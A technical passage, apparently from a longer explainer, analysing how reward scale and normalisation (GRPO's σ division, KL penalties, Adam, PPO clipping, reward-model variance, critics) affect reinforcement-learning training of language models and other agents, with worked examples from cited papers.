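This can cause problems when a reward includes small extra terms. *ViRA* is about agents that answer questions on very large photographs by zooming in, and a designer might subtract a small penalty from the reward for each extra zoom. Suppose all 12 answers in a group are correct, but one used an extra zoom and was penalized 0.01. That answer gets an advantage of −3.32 and the others get +0.30. A penalty of 0.0001 would give the same advantages. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1, so training discourages the extra zoom more strongly than the wrong answer.

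The alternative in the same paper subtracts a separate baseline for each group of answers but divides by the root mean square of all the advantages in the batch. The extra zoom then counts about 1/55 as much as the wrong answer, in line with how much each lowers the reward.

Suppose a batch has two prompts, each with one correct answer out of eight. The correct answer is worth 1 on one prompt and 10 on the other. Both correct answers get 2.65 if each prompt has its own σ, but they get 0.37 and 3.72 if the batch shares one scale.

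Which behaviour is better depends on why the rewards differ. Dividing by a separate σ for each prompt removes differences in reward scale. This is useful if one prompt's checker awards 10 points and another's awards 1 for no particular reason, but not if the designer meant the first prompt to count for more.

### A different KL coefficient for every prompt

The division also interacts with the KL penalty. For one prompt and a large group, GRPO climbs the objective

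J(π)/σ − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/σ)[J(π) − βσ·KL(π ‖ π_ref)],

where σ comes from the policy that wrote the answers and stays fixed during the update. As with normalised reward-model scores, the division has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by σ. Here, though, σ differs between prompts, and the division also multiplies each prompt's step by 1/σ.

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the model is right with probability p, then the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(p(1 − p)). The next table uses β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a popular training library.

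| Success rate | σ | Equivalent β on raw rewards | Step multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 0.012 | 3.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 0.004 | 10 |

Multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the third column by 10, which keeps the KL penalty in proportion to the rewards. But the column also varies unintentionally between prompts. The penalty is weakest relative to the raw reward on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It also weakens during training, because σ shrinks as the model settles on one answer.

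### What GRPO maximises when answers are right or wrong

Because the algorithm recomputes σ at every update, it isn't obvious what it maximises overall. For rewards of 1 and 0 there is a neat answer, which Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive in a few lines. Without normalisation, the average policy gradient for a prompt is ∇p, the direction that increases the success rate fastest. Dividing by σ turns it into

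∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p),

since the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Apart from any KL penalty, GRPO with large groups therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average of p.

Both functions increase with p, so for a single prompt they rank policies in the same order. Across several prompts, the rankings can differ when the success rate rises on one prompt and falls on another. Suppose an update raises the success rate on one prompt from 5% to 10% and lowers it on another from 50% to 42%. The average success rate falls by 1.5 percentage points. But 2 arcsin √p rises by 0.19 on the first prompt and falls by 0.16 on the second, so the update increases GRPO's objective.

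The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 4.6 at 5% or 95%, and 10 at 1% or 99%. That doesn't mean the extreme prompts dominate training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update for a group with both right and wrong answers is exactly

σ × (average of ∇log π over correct answers − average of ∇log π over wrong answers).

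The factor in front is σ with the division and σ² without it. A group with one correct answer in eight has σ = 0.33, and an evenly split group has σ = 0.5. If the bracket has the same size in both, the lopsided group's update is 44% as large as the even group's without the division and 66% as large with it. Dividing therefore gives lopsided groups more relative weight, but they still move the model less than evenly split ones.

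Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect using 215,608 mathematics problems with published success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. Assuming very large groups, problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation that started from the same success rates but used groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

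Small groups weaken the effect because in many of them every answer gets the same reward. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For a prompt with success rate p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 66% at a 5% success rate and averages 44% over the collection. Rescaling the rewards leaves these advantages at zero. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples new prompts to replace them.

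Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other transformation, to the success rate p itself, and they show that other weights easily produce other objectives. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives approximately the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Averaging only over the correct answers gives approximately log p. If a model could solve every prompt, all of these objectives would have the same optimum, and the choice would affect only how training reaches it. Davis and Recht compare the debate to the one over loss functions for classifiers, where the best choice varies by task.

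### The small constant in the denominator

A silent group has σ = 0, so step 4 would divide zero by zero. Programs avoid this by adding a small constant ε to the denominator, which makes all of the group's advantages zero.

The constant is in points, like σ, so it breaks the exact invariance. If all rewards are multiplied by c, the advantage becomes

c(r − μ)/(cσ + ε) = (r − μ)/(σ + ε/c),

which is what the original rewards would give with a constant of ε/c. With ε = 0.0001 and rewards of 1 and 0, the effect is negligible. If the correct answer in the group of eight is worth only 0.0001, however, its advantage drops from 2.65 to 0.66.

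Davis and Recht show that increasing the constant ε also moves the objective from the arcsine back towards the plain success rate. For rewards of 1 and 0, σ can't exceed 0.5, so when ε is large, every prompt is divided by nearly the same number. By the formula above, shrinking the rewards while ε stays fixed has the same effect on the objective and also makes the steps smaller.

The constant gives some protection against overreacting to tiny penalties, but only if they are no bigger than the constant. With ε = 0.0001, the answer with the extra zoom gets a normalized reward of −0.72 if the penalty for the zoom is 0.0001, but −3.20 if the penalty is 0.01.

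### Where training settles with a KL penalty

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what the division does to the balance between reward and KL penalty over many rounds. He assumes that each round finds the best policy for the current advantages, which stay fixed until the round ends. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum then applies, with advantages in place of rewards. A correct answer's advantage is (1 − p)/σ and a wrong answer's is −p/σ, a difference of 1/σ, so the odds of success after round n are

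pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = [p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] × exp(1/(βσₙ₋₁)),

where p_ref is the reference policy's success rate and σₙ₋₁ comes from the previous round. (His version has the small constant inside the square root. Without it, the recursion breaks down at success rates of exactly 0 and 1, and a resting point might not exist.)

The exponential is always greater than 1, so if the success rate settles, it settles above p_ref. Mroueh calls this success amplification. The one exception is a prompt that the reference policy never solves, because the odds of success start at zero and stay there.

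With p_ref = 0.01 and an unusually strong penalty, β = 5, the success rate goes from 0.010 to 0.070, then 0.022, 0.038 and 0.028, and converges to 0.031. It overshoots because σ is small when successes are rare, which makes the next update large. The higher success rate then increases σ, which makes the following update smaller. With the same β and p_ref = 0.001, the success rate never converges.

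Mroueh's recursion makes the strong assumption that each round optimises fully. With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.01, p jumps to 0.996 in one round and then converges to nearly 1. An algorithm that takes small steps and recomputes σ after each one performs gradient ascent on 2 arcsin √p − β·KL, and would stop at that function's peak at p = 0.146.

Mroueh tested the theory by training a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics at β = 0.1. Its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, and on a few questions the rate oscillated much as the recursion does. The rate barely changed on a question the model had never solved. At this β, the exponential is at least e²⁰, so the theory predicts near-perfect answers to almost any question with a success rate above zero. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of change much better than the predicted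 size. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors.

Vojnovic and Yun ask a related question: how does the final policy combine the rewards with the reference policy's preferences? In ordinary training from human feedback, it multiplies each reference probability by an exponential in the reward. GRPO doesn't do this, partly because of the division and partly because of how it estimates the penalty. It averages π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 over answers from the old policy, and once training has settled, the gradient of this average matches that of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The resulting policy satisfies

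π(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the average advantage of answer y under the final policy itself.

The denominator has to be positive, so every answer's advantage must end up below β. With rewards of 1 and 0, large groups and a success rate of p, a correct answer's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), which is below β only if p > 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, the success rate must therefore exceed 99.8%, even if the reference policy almost never succeeds. In groups of two, it only has to exceed 1 − β, or 96%.

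The next table compares final success rates for p_ref = 0.01, assuming large groups and small steps. "GRPO's penalty" means the estimate that Vojnovic and Yun analyse.

| β | Raw reward of 1 | Raw reward of 10 | Normalised, ordinary KL penalty | Normalised, GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.996 | 0.146 | 0.510 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.031 | 0.056 |

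Each normalised column has the same values for rewards of 1 and 10. The two columns differ from each other, so the same β still has different effects in different programs, for reasons unrelated to the rewards. Vojnovic and Yun show that subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and correcting the penalty so that it estimates the ordinary KL divergence, restores essentially the standard combination of reward and reference policy.

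### Arguments for dropping the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") appeared in 2025 and keeps the subtraction of the mean but drops the division by σ. As Bay and Yearick recount, its developers objected that the division introduces a "question-level difficulty bias" by giving too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. Without it, the algorithm maximises the success rate itself. (Dr. GRPO also drops a correction for the length of answers, which is a separate issue.)

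The objection is stronger when rewards combine several goals. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner for self-driving cars in simulation. The reward is zero at any step where the car hits something or leaves the drivable area, and otherwise depends on comfort, speed, progress and the time left before a possible collision. Nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so σ in those groups depended only on the less important goals.

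Suppose three of four planned routes earn 1 and the fourth earns 0.8 because it is uncomfortable. In another group, three earn 1 and the fourth earns 0 because it ends in a collision. GRPO gives the uncomfortable route and the collision the same advantage, −1.73. Tang and colleagues divide by a constant of 0.1 instead of the standard deviation, which would give −1.5 and −7.5.

On the standard test, the planner's collision-avoidance score was 94.83 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 93.87 with GRPO and rose to 97.32 with the fixed constant. GRPO scored higher on progress along the route, 94.11 to 91.94. This fits the explanation that GRPO improved the lesser goals at the expense of safety.

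Tang and colleagues divide by 0.1 instead of just dropping σ. They argue that if nothing replaces σ, the reward term shrinks, the KL penalty dominates and the planner stops improving. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so GRPO at least doubles the advantages, and people tune β with that amplification in place. The scaling law supports their argument, because dropping σ without changing β strengthens the penalty relative to the reward by a factor of 1/σ, which is 2 for an evenly split prompt and about 10 for one with a 1% success rate. Their evidence is indirect. Results were stable for constants from 0.0001 to 0.1, while constants that were too high reduced the benefit of training.

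This complicates any comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO that keeps the same nonzero β. A worse result without dividing by σ could mean that the division helps, or only that the penalty has become too strong.

### Arguments for keeping it

The main argument for dividing by σ is that it controls variance between prompts. If the model answers a prompt G times, the measured success rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/G), which depends on p. The corresponding estimate of 2 arcsin √p has a standard error of about 1/√G for every prompt, and statisticians have used this transformation since the 1930s for that reason. Bay and Yearick describe the difficulty bias as an unwanted effect of equalising the noise.

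Dividing by σ gives every prompt advantages of a similar size, which is convenient when rewards come from several sources with different scales. It doesn't make any one prompt's gradient more reliable, because it scales the signal and the noise by the same factor, whereas subtracting the mean does reduce noise.

Dividing by the standard deviation may also help with hard prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own adjustable parameter, and trained for 150 steps using groups of eight answers. Among the prompts that were initially the hardest quarter, the average success rate reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Larger steps alone could explain some of this gap, since the division at least doubles every update. The separate parameters also prevented training on one prompt from interfering with another, which happens in a real network.

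In small groups, hard prompts are boosted less than the formulas for large groups suggest. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, excluding groups whose answers all get the same reward, the average advantage of a correct answer to a hard prompt is too low. The paper proves that this bias remains after dividing by σ. For example, with a success rate of 5%, a correct answer should have a normalised advantage of 0.95/0.218 = 4.36. But if a group of eight contains a correct answer, its measured success rate is at least 12.5%, so that answer's advantage can't exceed 2.65. The paper's remedy adjusts the weight of each prompt using success rates from earlier batches, and improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks.

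### Comparisons in large training runs

The largest comparison suggests that the choice hardly matters for mathematics. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test design choices, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that dividing by a separate σ for each prompt, dividing by one σ for the whole batch, and not dividing at all performed similarly. They chose the batch version because it was marginally better and had a sounder theoretical basis. By contrast, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling on its success rate from 0.52 to 0.61.

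*ViRA* (2026) reports a similar result on its photograph questions. Its benchmark includes three versions of each photograph with different correct answers, and a set counts as solved only if the agent gets all three right. GRPO with a separate group for each version solved 59.3% of the sets. The paper's own method solved 63.3%, but only 58.7% without the extra weight it gives to solving a whole set. Without that weight, the method differs from GRPO mainly in using one scale for the batch, so the choice of scale seems to have made little difference here too.

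Neither study used a KL penalty, so the division couldn't change the balance between penalty and reward. Khatri and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of mathematical answers, so there were no minor goals for the division to magnify. The driving planner was trained with both a KL penalty and a reward with several parts, and the choice of divisor changed its collision score by 3.45 points.

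## Step sizes in policy updates

When rewards are not normalized and the objective has no penalty term, the size of the rewards affects training only through the length of each update. The plain policy gradient adds η∇J to the parameters, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying the rewards by c changes the update to ηc∇J, so rewards ten times larger have the same effect as a learning rate ten times higher.

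### Speed and path

In the two-action problem with rewards c and 0, the gradient is cp(1 − p) for θ₁ and −cp(1 − p) for θ₀. Each update therefore raises the log-odds of the good action, z = log(p/(1 − p)), by 2ηcp(1 − p). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* has the general rule for infinitesimal steps: the log-ratio of the probabilities of two actions a and b changes at the rate π(a)A(a) − π(b)A(b). Solving this for two actions from a start at p = 0.5 gives, after t small updates,

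ηct = z + sinh z, where sinh z = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2.

The table uses η = 0.01.

| Factor c | Updates to reach p = 0.9 | Updates to reach p = 0.99 | p after 664 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,640 | 54,100 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 664 | 5,410 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 66 | 541 | 0.992 |

All three learners pass through the same policies, but at speeds that differ by a factor of 100. If training stops after a fixed number of updates, they end up with different policies.

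Larger steps can also change the path, because in practice the learner estimates the gradient from the actions it tries. Suppose the two actions are worth 1 and 0.6, and the learner uses the simplest estimate, the reward times ∇log π for the action it just took. Both rewards are positive, so whichever action it takes becomes more likely. With ηc = 0.1, drawing the worse action first lowers p only from 0.5 to 0.485, and later draws make up for it. With ηc = 10, the same draw lowers p to 0.0025. The learner then takes the worse action almost every time, which lowers p further, and half of such runs need more than about 140,000 updates before they try the better action again.

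Subtracting the policy's average reward prevents this failure when there are two actions, because the worse one then has a negative advantage. With three or more actions, a mediocre action can still have a positive advantage, and a large step can make the policy choose it so often that it rarely tries better ones.

With an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by c changes the path the policy takes during training, however small the steps are, because c scales only the reward's part of the gradient.

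### Early stopping as a KL penalty

A different update rule makes the link between step size and KL penalties exact. Suppose that at each step the learner picks the policy that maximises

J(π) − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ πₜ),

where πₜ is its current policy. This is the KL-penalised problem from training on human feedback, with πₜ as the reference policy and 1/η as the coefficient. The solution is therefore

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ πₜ(a) exp(ηr(a)).

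This is the exponential-weights update, which Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, derives as a form of gradient descent that measures distance by KL divergence. Each step resets the reference policy to the current one, so by the earlier result for resets, T steps on fixed rewards lead to

π_T(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(ηT r(a)).

This policy is optimal under a KL penalty with β = 1/(ηT) and the starting policy as reference. In the earlier example with a good answer at probability 0.01, η = 0.1 gives the optimum for β = 0.2 after 50 steps and the optimum for β = 0.1 after 100. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a stronger penalty. If all rewards are ten times larger, 5 steps give the same policy that 50 gave before, so anyone who uses the number of steps to limit drift has to adjust it when the scale of the rewards changes.

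For the ordinary policy gradient the match is only approximate, because its update to each action's parameter contains an extra factor of π(a). Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 and each earns a reward of 1, while the wrong answers earn 0, have a total probability of 0.7 and share one parameter. Exponential weights keep the odds between the correct answers at 2 to 1. Under the policy gradient, even with exact gradients and tiny steps, the likelier answer grows faster, and the odds are about 14 to 1 by the time 99% of answers are correct. Rescaling the rewards changes only how quickly this happens. The effect may partly explain why trained models lose more variety than the formula for the KL-penalised optimum predicts.

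### Choosing a learning rate without knowing the range of rewards

Exponential weights come from online learning, a field that studies learners who face a sequence of losses that need not follow any pattern. (A loss is a reward with its sign reversed.) In each round the learner divides its probability among N actions and then observes the loss of every action. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action. For losses between 0 and 1, de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give the standard guarantee that regret after T rounds is at most

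log N/η + ηT/8.

If η is too low, the learner is slow to favour the best action and the first term is large. If η is too high, it overreacts to individual rounds and the second term is large. The sum of the two terms is smallest when η = √(8 log N/T).

When losses span a range S instead of 1, the bound becomes log N/η + ηS²T/8, and the best η is S times smaller, so setting it requires knowing S. If η is set for a range ten times too large or too small, the bound is about five times what the best η would give. In *Scale-Free Online Learning*, Orabona and Pál (2016) describe learning rates like this as disguised bounds on the size of the losses, and they call scale-invariant algorithms "scale-free".

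AdaHedge, the algorithm that de Rooij and colleagues propose, sets η from the losses it has already met. In each round it computes the learner's average loss, h = Σ w(a)ℓ(a), where w(a) is the probability of action a and ℓ(a) is its loss. It also computes a smoothed version,

m = −(1/η) log Σ w(a) exp(−ηℓ(a)),

which is never larger than h. The gap h − m is large when losses differ a lot between actions that still have substantial probability. AdaHedge adds up these gaps in a running total D and uses η = log N/D in the next round. Before the first round D is 0 and η is infinite, which means dividing all the probability equally among the actions with the lowest total loss so far.

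Suppose the good action always has loss 0 and the bad one always has loss c. In the first round the actions are tied, so w is 0.5 for each, h = 0.5c and m = 0. That gives D = 0.5c and η = 1.386/c. The good action's probability in the second round is then

1/(1 + exp(−(1.386/c)·c)) = 0.8

for any c, and in the third round it is 0.915.

De Rooij and colleagues prove this invariance for any sequence of losses. AdaHedge produces exactly the same probabilities if every loss is multiplied by c and a constant is added, even if the constant differs from round to round. The proof is by induction. If D is c times larger and η is c times smaller at the start of a round, then h − m is also c times larger, so the relation still holds at the start of the next round. AdaHedge doesn't need to know the range of the losses, and the main term in its worst-case bound is only √2 times what the best fixed η would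 give.

One weakness of AdaHedge is that η never rises, because the total D never falls. A few difficult early rounds can therefore keep η small for the rest of the run. De Rooij and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds in which one action took the lead in the first round and never lost it. Always choosing the leading action gave a regret of 0.5, while AdaHedge's regret came close to its worst-case bound. They propose FlipFlop, which alternates between the two strategies. It is also scale-free, and its regret is at most a constant multiple of the leader-following strategy's, plus a constant.

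Neither method can simply replace the optimiser in reinforcement learning, where an agent observes the reward only for the action it took. But setting the step size from past data does carry over. AdaGrad, a predecessor of the optimisers now common in deep learning, divides each parameter's learning rate by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Orabona points out that AdaGrad's updates therefore stay the same even if each parameter's gradient is scaled by a different constant factor.

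### What Adam cancels

Adam, the most popular optimiser with momentum, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, write out the update, which with the usual settings is

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

θ ← θ + η m̂/(√v̂ + ε),

where m̂ = m/(1 − 0.9ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − 0.999ᵗ) correct for the fact that both averages start at zero, and t counts updates. (The sign is plus because the goal here is to increase reward.)

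Multiplying every gradient by c multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c, so if ε is zero, the update doesn't change. When the gradient is constant, the ratio is 1 or −1 and the parameter moves by η at every update, whatever the size of the rewards. Adam's learning rate therefore needs no correction when rewards grow tenfold. Dividing it by 10, as a plain policy gradient requires, would make learning ten times slower. (For a critic this property is less convenient, because its outputs have to grow with the rewards.)

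The constant ε makes the invariance only approximate, as does the constant in GRPO's denominator. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a common default, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ gives 99% of a full step. If the rewards shrink by a factor of 1,000, the gradient falls to 10⁻⁹ and the step falls to 9% of full size. Gradients this small are plausible in a large network, where each of many parameters contributes a little. Orabona argues that AdaGrad's version of the constant is unnecessary, because the program can skip any parameter whose gradient is zero.

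Computer arithmetic also has a fixed scale. In the 16-bit format FP16, positive numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ round to that value or to zero, so small gradients can vanish before they reach the optimiser. As Blake, Orr and Luschi (2023) explain in *Unit Scaling*, the usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a constant before computing gradients, then divide the gradients by the same constant. The two operations would cancel in exact arithmetic, and help only because the computer rounds between them.

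Adam also doesn't cancel a factor that changes during training. Ellis and colleagues analyse a parameter whose gradient is constant for a long time and then suddenly becomes k times larger. The average m adjusts within tens of updates, while v takes thousands. The next table gives the update size from their formula, with 1 as the normal size.

| Updates since the change | Gradient becomes 10 times larger | Gradient becomes 10 times smaller |
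|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 17 | 5.2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

An agent that finds a large reward for the first time could take a series of oversized steps just when its data are least reliable. If someone cuts the reward scale during a run, learning slows for thousands of updates and then recovers on its own.

To fix this, Ellis and colleagues reset the counter t, but not the averages, whenever the agent starts on a new batch of experience. When the gradient jumps by a very large factor, this keeps the update size close to 1. Over a billion steps of training on the survival game Craftax, it improved results, most clearly on the hardest achievements, whereas resetting the averages as well made results far worse. However, the improvement might come from something other than handling jumps. When the gradient doesn't jump, resetting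 t lowers the step size over the course of each batch, and gradually lowering the learning rate is a common way to stabilise training.

Rescaling the gradient does not change the balance between reward and regularisation. With an entropy bonus, the optimiser receives the sum c∇J + α∇H and rescales it as a whole. When the rewards are small, the best policy for this objective is still close to random. Adam reaches that policy at normal speed, whereas a plain gradient is slow.

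### Limiting the KL divergence of each step

Another way to remove the reward factor is to fix how far the policy may move in one update. For a small parameter change d, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately ½dᵀFd. The matrix F, called the Fisher information, depends only on the policy. If g is the gradient of J and κ is the largest divergence allowed, the change that raises J most is

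d = √(2κ/(gᵀF⁻¹g)) F⁻¹g.

The direction F⁻¹g is the natural gradient. Multiplying rewards by c multiplies F⁻¹g by c and the square-root factor by 1/c, so the update stays the same. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) is based on this rule, and its limit κ has no unit.

In the two-action problem, the rule raises the log-odds z by √(2κ/(p(1 − p))). With κ = 0.01, the first step from p = 0.5 leads to p = 0.57 at every reward scale. The step doesn't depend on c because the limit on divergence is fixed. With a fixed learning rate instead of that limit, the natural gradient raises z by ηc per step, exactly as exponential weights do.

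A plain gradient step shrinks when the actions hardly differ in value, but a step with a fixed KL budget doesn't, so the policy still moves the full distance when the estimated gradient is mostly noise. If g also contains the gradient of an entropy bonus, c still affects the direction of the step.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a simpler and more widely used method, and it treats the reward factor differently. It reuses each batch of experience for several updates and keeps track of the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities. Ellis and colleagues write its objective for one action as

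min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − 0.2, 1 + 0.2)·A],

with 0.2 as a typical setting. Once a good action's ratio exceeds 1.2, or a bad action's falls below 0.8, the objective is flat and that action no longer contributes to the gradient. Where this happens depends only on ρ and the sign of the advantage, so the thresholds don't move with the rewards. Inside them, the gradient is still proportional to c.

Suppose p starts at 0.5, clipping removes the gradient once p passes 0.6, and the optimiser takes plain gradient steps with η = 0.1. Reaching the threshold takes about 80 updates for c = 0.1 and 9 for c = 1. With only 20 updates per batch, clipping has no effect when c = 0.1. For c = 100, the first update raises p to 0.993, which clipping can't prevent because it acts only after the policy has crossed the threshold. PPO usually uses Adam, which cancels a constant c, and clipping then limits further movement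 past the threshold. The reward scale still affects the balance between the policy objective and an entropy bonus, or a critic's loss on shared parameters.

### Reward models that barely separate the answers

So far c has been a single adjustable number. Learning can also be slow because the current policy's answers all get similar rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using the reward variance, the variance of the reward over a policy's answers to one prompt. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies this variance by c².

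Their main theorem considers a language model that follows the exact gradient in infinitesimal steps, with or without a KL penalty. The time t until the average reward on a prompt rises by a given amount satisfies

t ≥ C/V^(1/3),

where V is the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the desired rise, the KL coefficient, the length of the answers and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The bound also covers progress on the true reward, when training uses an imperfect stand-in. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly.

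Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly, so it doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy in which each answer has its own parameter, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while another raises the true reward quickly despite ranking almost every pair wrongly. The second model only needs to score one good answer far above the rest.

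For their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled with ArmoRM, varying the share that compared the policy's own answers from 0% to 100%. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved the scores closer together. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale and trained the policy for six passes over the data with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. They ran each setting three times.

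| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model trained on 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

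The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes, even training on the true reward did worse than training on one of the learned models. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the true reward. The negative sign means little, because these figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which was perfectly accurate and low in variance by design. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because with learned models the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

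In the theorem's setting, a higher learning rate can fix the slow runs if the compression just multiplies every reward by the same small number and there is no KL penalty. Dividing all rewards by 10 then makes learning exactly ten times slower, and multiplying the learning rate η by 10 restores the original speed. The theorem guarantees a slowdown of at least 4.6 times, so its bound is loose here. In the experiment, the standard deviation of the compressed reward was 2.4 times smaller than that of the top row, which is not a large gap for a higher learning rate to make up.

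Razin and colleagues tried multiplying the rewards, and in preliminary runs the trends stayed the same. They suggest that noise may dominate the estimated gradient when the variance is low, and that multiplying the rewards amplifies this noise. But multiplying the rewards amplifies the signal by the same factor, so noise can't explain why a uniformly compressed reward should be worse than the original. If their optimiser was Adam, a constant factor would have had little effect. The preliminary runs therefore don't rule out that the scale of the rewards caused part of the slowdown.

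Changing the learning rate can't fix other causes of low variance. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the policy answers correctly 1% of the time, the reward variance is only 0.0099, and a batch of 69 answers has an even chance of containing no correct one. The update from such a batch is zero at any η, as it is for a GRPO group with identical rewards. Learning then requires more samples or a better starting policy, because the rewards give no information about which answers are better.

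Rewards can also be compressed unevenly. Suppose the policy nearly always gives one of two answers, with rewards of 0.500 and 0.501, and one time in a million gives a third answer worth 1. The overall range is reasonable, but nearly all the rewards the policy receives are within 0.001 of each other. Multiplying by 1,000 would widen the common gap to 1 point and the rare answer's lead to about 500, so a plain gradient update could be enormous when that answer appears. When prompts differ in reward variance, multiplying all rewards by the same factor also leaves the signal from the lowest-variance prompts as weak as before relative to the noise from the others. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their own standard deviation σ would put the prompts on the same scale, but it would also amplify the 0.001 gap if that gap is just an error in the reward model.

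Razin and colleagues' second experiment shows the danger of magnifying errors. They trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, again normalised to a common scale, and the best reward model differed between language models. One reward model had the largest reward variance for every starting policy but the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark, 65.4 against 90.9 for the highest. Training with it increased its own reward fastest, but because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a higher true reward.

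## Value networks: target size, optimisers and approximation error

If all rewards grow tenfold, a critic's outputs must grow tenfold too because they estimate return, while a policy's outputs can stay the same because they are probabilities. Whether the larger rewards change learning depends on the form of the critic and its optimiser.

### Linear critics, deep critics and Adam

The linear critic described earlier, V(s) = w·x(s), passes the test completely under plain gradient descent, which adds ηδx(s) to the weights after each step, where δ is the critic's error. If a second copy receives rewards cr and has weights cw at some step, as it does at the start when all weights are zero, its error is

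cr + γcw·x(s′) − cw·x(s) = cδ,

and its new weights are cw + ηcδx(s) = c[w + ηδx(s)]. The factor c therefore carries over to every later step, and the estimates are scale-equivariant. If each update closes 1% of the distance to a fixed target, 230 updates close 90% of it, whether the target is 0.1 or 10.

The proof doesn't hold for Adam, because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. As long as the error shrinks steadily, no weight moves by more than η per update, so if the target is ten times larger, the weights have ten times as far to move with the same maximum step.

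When a critic has a hidden layer, its gradient descent steps can grow faster than the error. The simplest such critic multiplies two weights, V = uv, where u is the hidden weight and v the output weight. With step size η and error δ, gradient descent adds ηδv to u and ηδu to v. The hidden weight's step therefore grows with both the error and the output weight, which has to grow to reach a larger target.

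The table shows how many updates each critic needs to get 90% of the way to a target of c. Gradient descent uses η = 0.01 and Adam uses η = 0.001. The linear critics start at zero and the two-layer critic starts with u = v = 0.1.

| Target c | Linear, gradient descent | Two layers, gradient descent | Linear, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 2,200 | at least 90 |
| 1 | 230 | 340 | at least 900 |
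| 10 | 230 | 47 | at least 9,000 |

With targets above 100, the two-layer critic overshoots and never settles.

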